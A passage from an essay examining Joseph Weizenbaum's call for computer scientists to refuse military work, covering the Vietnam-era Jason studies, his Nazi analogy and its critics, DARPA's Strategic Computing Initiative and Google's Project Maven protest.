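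But he was guessing about their motives. They may have felt strongly that the bombing was wrong and judged that McNamara, who had already heard plenty of moral arguments, would listen only to a technical one. If the barrier had replaced the bombing of the North, it might have spared many civilians, so someone who cared about those civilians had some reason to offer it. But the scientists could only make the offer, and Johnson and McNamara were free to accept the new weapon and continue the bombing.

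Scientists can make a technical argument without proposing a new weapon. In another Jason study, finished in March 1967, Freeman Dyson, Steven Weinberg and two colleagues examined whether the United States should use tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Loose talk of doing so had alarmed them, but they argued on military grounds that it would gain little and would expose American forces to similar attacks, and they proposed no alternative. It isn't clear that the study influenced anybody, but it did no harm, and it suggests that the mistake in 1966 was more in proposing mines than in appealing to effectiveness.

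Secrecy also makes it hard to judge everyone else at MIT by the barrier study. *Science Against the People*, a 1972 antiwar booklet reprinted in Parallel Narratives, complained that Jason members were "not free to answer" questions about their work. The Pentagon Papers had revealed the study only in 1971. Other MIT professors could not have protested in 1966 against a report they had never heard of, whereas every German professor could see which of his colleagues had gone.

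### "Instant Auschwitz"

In *Not Without Us*, a 1986 address to computer professionals, Weizenbaum moved the comparison from Vietnam to nuclear weapons, which he called an "Instant Auschwitz". Drawing on Elie Wiesel, the writer and Auschwitz survivor, he said that people must learn to believe that the impossible is possible. While writing his book, he had already told Mumford that nobody believes reports of atrocities until it is too late to prevent them. His father's friends in Berlin had not believed that the Nazis were talking about them.

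Wiesel drew a similar lesson in *War and Peace*. He argued that another world war would end life on the planet, and hoped that the memory of recent disasters would help people tell their leaders so. Weizenbaum addressed the engineers instead, because the leaders could not build the weapons without them.

Others made the same comparison. The Economist's *What would nuclear war look like in the 21st century?* quotes John Rubel, a Pentagon official who attended a briefing on the American war plan around 1960: "I thought of the Wannsee conference." Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, wrote that the Joint Chiefs expected their plan to kill some 600 million people, "a hundred Holocausts". Robert Jay Lifton and Eric Markusen's 1990 book *The Genocidal Mentality* compared weapons designers with Nazi doctors. Kirkus Reviews called the analogy "overblown",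 despite their caveats.

The comparison combines three claims: that silence is a choice, that ordinary professional work can serve mass murder, and that the American case was morally like the German one. Krayer's letter is good evidence that silence was a choice, at least in 1933. Ordinary work certainly served mass murder. Engineers at Topf & Sons, an Erfurt maker of brewery equipment and crematorium ovens, designed the ovens for Auschwitz. One of the engineers, Fritz Sander, tried to patent a more efficient model in 1942. He was solving a hard technical problem, as Weizenbaum had been with the crumpled checks.

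It is much harder to show that the American case was morally similar. Sander told his Soviet interrogators in 1946 that he had only done what aircraft engineers do in wartime, since their planes also kill people. The comparison was a bad excuse, because Auschwitz existed to kill people who threatened nobody. Most people who worked on nuclear weapons believed that they were preventing a war. They might have been catastrophically wrong, but the belief was not absurd. The United States killed very large numbers of civilians in Vietnam, but it was not trying to exterminate a people.

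Lederberg thought the argument from Nazi Germany was "confused". He took Weizenbaum to fear that if machines came to mirror human intelligence, people would feel justified in treating one another as mere machines. Lederberg replied that the most savage tyrannies he could find in history, including Nazism, had firmly believed in a special life force, but thought that one people or creed had more than its share of it.

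This objection weakens the claim of moral likeness as Weizenbaum made it at Klagenfurt, but not the claims about silence and ordinary work, which don't depend on what anyone believes about minds. Weizenbaum was attacking *Mind Children*, in which the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that intelligent robots would replace humanity and that little of value would be lost. He said that he feared the idea more than the robots, because people who think of a human being as a copyable pattern may come to find nuclear war less terrible. Lederberg replied, correctly, that the Nazis needed no such idea, but he went too far in adding that people who study the mechanisms of life are the least likely to sacrifice others to an ideology. The geneticist Otmar von Verschuer, Mengele's mentor at Frankfurt, later received blood samples from Auschwitz.

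Dissent was less dangerous in a democracy, which also weakens the analogy but hardly excuses the American scientists. A German who kept quiet in 1943 could say he feared for his life, which an MIT professor in 1969 could not. In 1968, Kistiakowsky broke with the Pentagon over the war. He kept his professorship at Harvard and spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons.

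## Military AI research in the 1980s and the call to refuse

In July 1986 Weizenbaum told a conference on work and information technology in Karlsruhe, West Germany, what a computer scientist who shared his worries ought to do about them. The speakers came from Siemens, universities, a nuclear research centre, trade unions and employers' associations. He revised the German text for a monthly journal, and an association of computer scientists for peace that he had helped to found later reprinted it as *Ohne uns geht's nicht weiter* (Weizenbaum, 2021). Its English title is *Not Without Us*.

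He meant the title literally. He argued that nobody could have developed the weapons of the day without the serious and even enthusiastic help of computer specialists, so these specialists shared the blame for the arms race and had the power to stop it. He had little patience with colleagues who carried placards on peace marches but never asked whether their daily work went into the weapons they were protesting.

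### The kitten and the bear

A student described to Weizenbaum the system he planned to build for his doctorate. A child of six or seven sits in front of a colour screen that shows a kitten and a little bear. The child tells the bear to say thank you whenever it gets something, and a pleasant synthetic voice confirms that it has understood. When the child then tells the kitten to give its friend the ball, the kitten hands it over and the bear thanks it. The program has to understand speech, turn a spoken order into a change in its own code, and fit the change in seamlessly. Weizenbaum thought this was far from trivial, and he also found it touching.

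He then moved the scene to a fighter plane. The pilot's computerised assistant reports a column of enemy tanks and asks for orders. The pilot tells it not to bother him when it sees such a thing, but to destroy the tanks and make a note of it. The assistant fires the missiles. The two scenes are similar because the child and the pilot both give the machine a standing rule, and turning a spoken rule into new behaviour was a hard part of the student's project.

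The pilot's assistant Weizenbaum mentioned was one of three systems in the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA (formerly ARPA) announced in October 1983. The Army was to get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to help fly and fight a combat aircraft, and the Navy a system to help the commander of an aircraft-carrier group manage a battle. DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. The three applications would "pull" the technology along by setting the requirements for vision, speech and reasoning. Universities would do much of the research, and industry would build the military systems from the results.

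Weizenbaum told ben-Aaron that the military itself described the initiative as "fundamentally three weapons systems and nothing else". But of the $295 million that DARPA planned to spend in the first three years, only $48 million was for the three applications, and $159 million was for general technology. A student on one of the general technology grants might work on speech for years without working on a weapon. The weapons still shaped the research, however. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA chose its targets for speech recognition with the three applications in mind. The targets included 10,000 words in an office and 500 words in a noisy place, such as a cockpit. Time described an experimental fighter at an Air Force base in Ohio that recognised 200 spoken commands, including orders to drop bombs.

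The initiative never produced the thinking machines it promised, and its pilot's associate got little further than simulators. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, puts the initiative's cost at about $1 billion over ten years. However, Weizenbaum had not claimed that this student's code would end up in an aircraft. He allowed that the student might have no military money and might never have heard of the initiative. He was troubled that the student pictured a kitten, while the research might one day help to burn a young man much like himself, with parents and perhaps a girlfriend. He called this psychological distance "astronomical" and thought it allowed people first not to know what their work was for and eventually not to ask.

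### What to ask, and in what order

As a remedy, Weizenbaum proposed that engineers start by dropping euphemisms. He told ben-Aaron to say "the military" instead of "defense", and then to say that the computer is involved with killing people. At Karlsruhe he also objected to saying that computers "see", "understand" or "decide". He thought such words made computer scientists less able to judge the quality of their own work and to become conscious of its end use.

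The word "defense" makes a weapon sound more harmless than it is, while "understand" makes a program sound more intelligent than it is. Overstating a program's intelligence can also kill people, if a commander trusts a machine that can't tell a tank from a bus. Weizenbaum's own replacement for "nuclear weapon" was "mass murder machine", which isn't neutral because it makes keeping such a weapon wrong by definition, even to prevent a war.

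Once the language is clear, the engineer asks what he is actually doing, what the final use of the work will be, and whether he is content or ashamed to have contributed to it. Carloni (2025) put these questions on the opening page of *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis on medical imaging.

An engineer has to judge how a technology will be used in the society he lives in. In what Weizenbaum called an "abstract ideal society", nobody could say whether a helicopter would serve as a gunship or rescue people from a mountain pass. But he told ben-Aaron that in the United States of 1985 it was perfectly obvious that the military would adopt something like the computer. The engineer can therefore ask who is paying for the work, who is waiting for the result and what they did with the last one, instead of the unanswerable question of what the technology could do. The answers can change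 over time. Companies now pay for much of the leading AI research, so an engineer in 2026 would have to look at their customers as well as at the Pentagon.

Weizenbaum asked people to imagine doing the killing themselves. During a hostage crisis, a famous American journalist had proposed that Israel shoot a certain number of its prisoners, ten as Weizenbaum remembered it, for every day the hostages remained captive. Weizenbaum thought that anyone tempted by this idea should ask whether he could look the men in the eye, pick one, shoot him with a pistol, go on to the next, and come back the following day. He put the same question to an imaginary former colleague working on a parallel computer that could simulate new hydrogen bombs. He asked whether the colleague, having stood in Hiroshima in 1945 and watched people die without their skin, would do that again by hand. Weizenbaum thought that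 someone who answers no has to stop the work.

This has obvious faults as a test of right and wrong. Many people could not bring themselves to amputate a leg, and some soldiers have shot prisoners without much trouble. It also leaves out probability, which is central to the case for nuclear deterrence, the view that the weapons exist so that nobody uses them. Weizenbaum allowed for this objection. If the colleague would carry on because he believed that only something so terrible could keep the peace, "then we can discuss it". The test seems better at showing whether a person understands what he is helping to do than whether he should do it.

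The last step is to decide and act on the decision. Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) recalls in *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason* that Weizenbaum had put the matter more briefly at a conference near Vienna in 1979, where he gave computer scientists a minimal rule: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do." The rule doesn't specify what people ought not do, but the Karlsruhe procedure at least gives engineers a way to find out what they think.

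He had asked broader questions in "Once More: A Computer Revolution", a 1978 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Roughly Daily reprints the five that close it:

- Who benefits from technological progress, and who are its victims?
- What limits should people generally, and scientists and engineers particularly, put on the uses of computation?
- What does the computer do to human dignity and to people's image of themselves, apart from its effects on economies and on war?
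- What irreversible forces does the worship of high technology set going?
- Will our children be able to live in the world we are building?

Weizenbaum said that people almost never asked such questions. An engineer can't settle the last three at his desk, and perhaps nobody can. The first is close to the question of end use but includes the victims, whom a project's sponsors seldom mention.

In the mid-1980s Weizenbaum gave two public lectures at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The second, on the arms race, made some listeners uncomfortable. Others complained that they already knew they should think about consequences and wanted to hear which work to give up. He named machine vision and programs that rewrite themselves in response to ordinary language, but otherwise talked about grey areas. Fleischman, drawing on thirteen years of teaching computer ethics at Villanova University, reports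 in *The Unteachable Moment* that robotic weapons attract technically minded students and that developing them "may seem an unavoidable imperative". Fleischman built the course around Weizenbaum's 1972 article, but the students found it hard to understand.

### "Only a tool"

When a summary of the Waterloo lectures appeared in an online newsgroup, one reader objected that banning machine vision would be like banning automatic transmissions because tanks can have them. This is the neutral-tool argument that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself, so its makers are not responsible for its uses. Scientists often add that they can't know the uses in advance.

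Weizenbaum used the Draper Laboratory, in the building next to his office, as his example. It worked almost entirely on guiding missiles and navigating submarines. MIT had separated from the laboratory in 1973, after antiwar protests, but the missile work had continued under another owner. Some of the laboratory's scientists told him that their work had brought men to the moon and back just as surely as it would bring a missile to Moscow, and that they could not know beforehand which purpose it would serve.

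Weizenbaum agreed that a computer can serve good or evil, and he did not claim that tools carry values of their own. But he rejected the argument that their makers could not know how they would be used. The military had taken up flight, nuclear fission, communications and much else, so he put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed that a new technique would be an exception. This is a strong reply to the people at Draper, who knew who their customer was. It is also fair to the student with the kitten, who would only have to find out how his work might be used.

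But if the military can use nearly everything, knowing that it can use a project doesn't help an engineer choose between projects. He must either give up almost all research or find a way to judge how much each project would serve the military. Weizenbaum did not offer one, and at Waterloo he said he would accept the end of research if necessary. He also exaggerated when he told ben-Aaron that every triumph of the previous fifty years was "used primarily in military terms". He included lasers, which by then were carrying telephone calls through optical fibre.

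Computer vision is the hardest case for Weizenbaum because he singled it out. He argued at Karlsruhe that every advance in teaching computers to see would make cruise missiles more accurate. Computer vision has made them more accurate, but it also helps radiologists find tumours. Carloni's thesis, which opens with Weizenbaum's questions, is about computer vision, and part of it deals with classifying masses in breast scans. If everyone had followed Weizenbaum's advice in 1986, Carloni might have had nothing to improve. An engineer could draw a more usable rule from the Karlsruhe talk by asking how many steps lie between the work and the killing, and whether the military is paying for those steps. That rule would exclude most of Draper's work and permit Carloni's, but it would give little guidance on the kitten.

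### Television sets and germ warfare

Supporters of military research also pointed to its civilian by-products. A member of Weizenbaum's own laboratory had suggested in print that the Strategic Computing Initiative might give people televisions that changed channel on a spoken command. Weizenbaum gave Der Spiegel another example: more than 25 years earlier, a colleague at Lockheed had shown him a tiny tape cassette that would help steer missiles, and it took almost twenty years to reach office dictation machines.

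Weizenbaum told ben-Aaron that most American doctors would refuse to work on germ warfare, even if someone promised that antitoxins and other useful medicines would come out of it. He said they would reply that if we want antitoxins, we should work on antitoxins. He wished that engineers would take the same attitude.

Weizenbaum's logic is good, but the revulsion he admired in doctors had not prevented work on germ weapons. Scientists, some of them physicians, worked on American germ weapons for a quarter of a century, and the programme ended in 1969 because President Nixon decided to end it. A treaty banned such weapons a few years later, but the Soviet Union went on employing thousands of people to make them.

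Researchers who want to work directly on something useful also need funding. As late as 1976, the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, funded most basic research in academic computer science. *Military direction of academic CS research*, a viewpoint article in the American computing profession's main journal, *Communications of the ACM*, reported that by 1985 the foundation's share was much smaller than the Defense Department's. It concluded that military agencies now directed most of the field's academic research. Weizenbaum told a Boston audience in about 1985 that a student who wanted to work on something with no military purpose might find the money but not a supervisor, because the initiative had absorbed the whole laboratory. The 1976 figures suggest that this situation was recent and reversible, but a single student could not reverse a change in funding across the whole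 field.

### What one person can do

Weizenbaum called the individual's belief that he is powerless the most widespread mental illness of the time, and said it was self-fulfilling. He briefly dismissed the excuse that "someone else will" do the work, noting that it would also justify robbing a sleeping drunk, and spent longer on what would make a refusal effective. A strike by scientists obviously would be, but he had "much more modest" measures in mind. He said courage is as infectious as fear, and he hoped to wake up some students and colleagues, to exchange encouragement with people who already agreed with him, and to make the subject respectable enough to debate.

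Measures this modest are easy to meet, since almost any speech encourages somebody, but Weizenbaum's efforts also had some visible results. Fuchs-Kittowski credits him with helping to found both the German association and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) in the United States. However, CPSR's early members mostly argued on different grounds from his. Finn and DuPont's history of the group describes how it analysed military plans and criticised them on technical grounds, by showing the limits of computers in battle. The software engineer David Parnas also argued on technical grounds when he resigned in 1985 from a panel advising on the planned missile shield known as "Star Wars". He had no objection to military work and had done a good deal of it. He resigned because he thought nobody could ever trust the software, and people who would have ignored a pacifist listened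 to his reasons.

Weizenbaum based his larger hopes on the abolition of slavery. Abolition had looked impossible in America 150 years earlier because the whole Southern economy depended on slavery, though a few dreamers in Massachusetts thought otherwise. The example shows that people can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it is a poor model for a campaign of refusal, because freeing the slaves took a civil war and a constitutional amendment.

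At Karlsruhe, Weizenbaum said that in the "madhouse" of sovereign nations, a state needs its military as a city needs a fire brigade. But no city, he added, wants a fire station on every corner, or a brigade that burns down the neighbouring villages as a sideline. This limit is sensible, but it leaves a gap in his argument. If a country needs some weapons, some engineers have to build them, and an engineer who asks himself Weizenbaum's questions learns only whether he can bear to be one of them. A country would not obviously be safer if scruples kept all its most thoughtful engineers out of weapons work.

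### Debate instead of refusal

Beusmans and Wieckert (1989) accepted much of this but drew a milder conclusion. They had taught an undergraduate course on military computing at the University of California, Irvine, and in *Computing, research, and war* they argued that computer scientists have power and therefore responsibilities. They wanted the profession to examine its ties to the military openly, not to cut them or turn down military money as a rule, although they thought some people were justified in doing so. One of their students reported having studied computer science without realising how much advancing technology meant for the military.

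Debate was less demanding than refusal, but it still carried professional risks. Their own department was unusual in supporting such research at all, and they warned that people who pursued it had trouble finding jobs and getting promoted. They did not say what should happen if the grant was still on offer after the debate ended. Weizenbaum thought each person must then decide, and they hardly disagreed with him.

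People who object to military plans can also tell the planners so. In *My life as a NATO collaborator*, Borenstein (1989), a pacifist who had marched against the Vietnam War at fifteen, recalls telling an officer that some of the officer's ideas were extremely dangerous. The officer replied that he should come, then, because they wanted to know about any dangers. If Borenstein had refused, NATO would not have heard his warning. But the scientists who designed the electronic barrier in 1966 had also hoped to do good from the inside, and the generals adopted only the part of their proposal they liked.

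According to *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, Weizenbaum himself taught at MIT until he retired in 1988, while the Defense Department paid for much of the research around him. He used this as an example in his lectures. Staying did not break his rule, which concerned the end use of a person's own work. But he was asking students to risk careers that had barely begun, while he held a professorship. The best defence of his staying is that students in a military-funded laboratory needed to hear him more than most, which is similar to Borenstein's reason for talking to NATO.

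### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 engineers at Google tried something close to the collective refusal that Weizenbaum had asked for. The Pentagon had started Project Maven the year before to develop software that could pick out people and vehicles in drone video, and Google was supplying some of the machine vision. When the news website Gizmodo revealed Google's role in March, the company said the technology was for "non-offensive uses only". Its staff were still concerned about the end use. Several thousand signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and published principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons.

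The work went on without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over a central part of it, and other firms, including Amazon and Microsoft, also worked on Maven. In February 2024 an American military official told Bloomberg that this kind of software had helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In terms of the earlier invented example, the chance of replacement turned out to be close to 1, and there is no public evidence that the protest delayed the system much. The protest did better by Weizenbaum's modest measures, since it made military AI a public issue and kept one of the most capable companies to a promise for more than six years. In February 2025 Google dropped the promise, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Google engineers who object to weapons work can still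 refuse it, but they can no longer point to a company rule against it. In December 2025 the Pentagon made Google's Gemini the first model on its new AI platform for military staff, and in March 2026 Reuters reported that the Pentagon was making Palantir's Maven system a permanent programme with its own funding.
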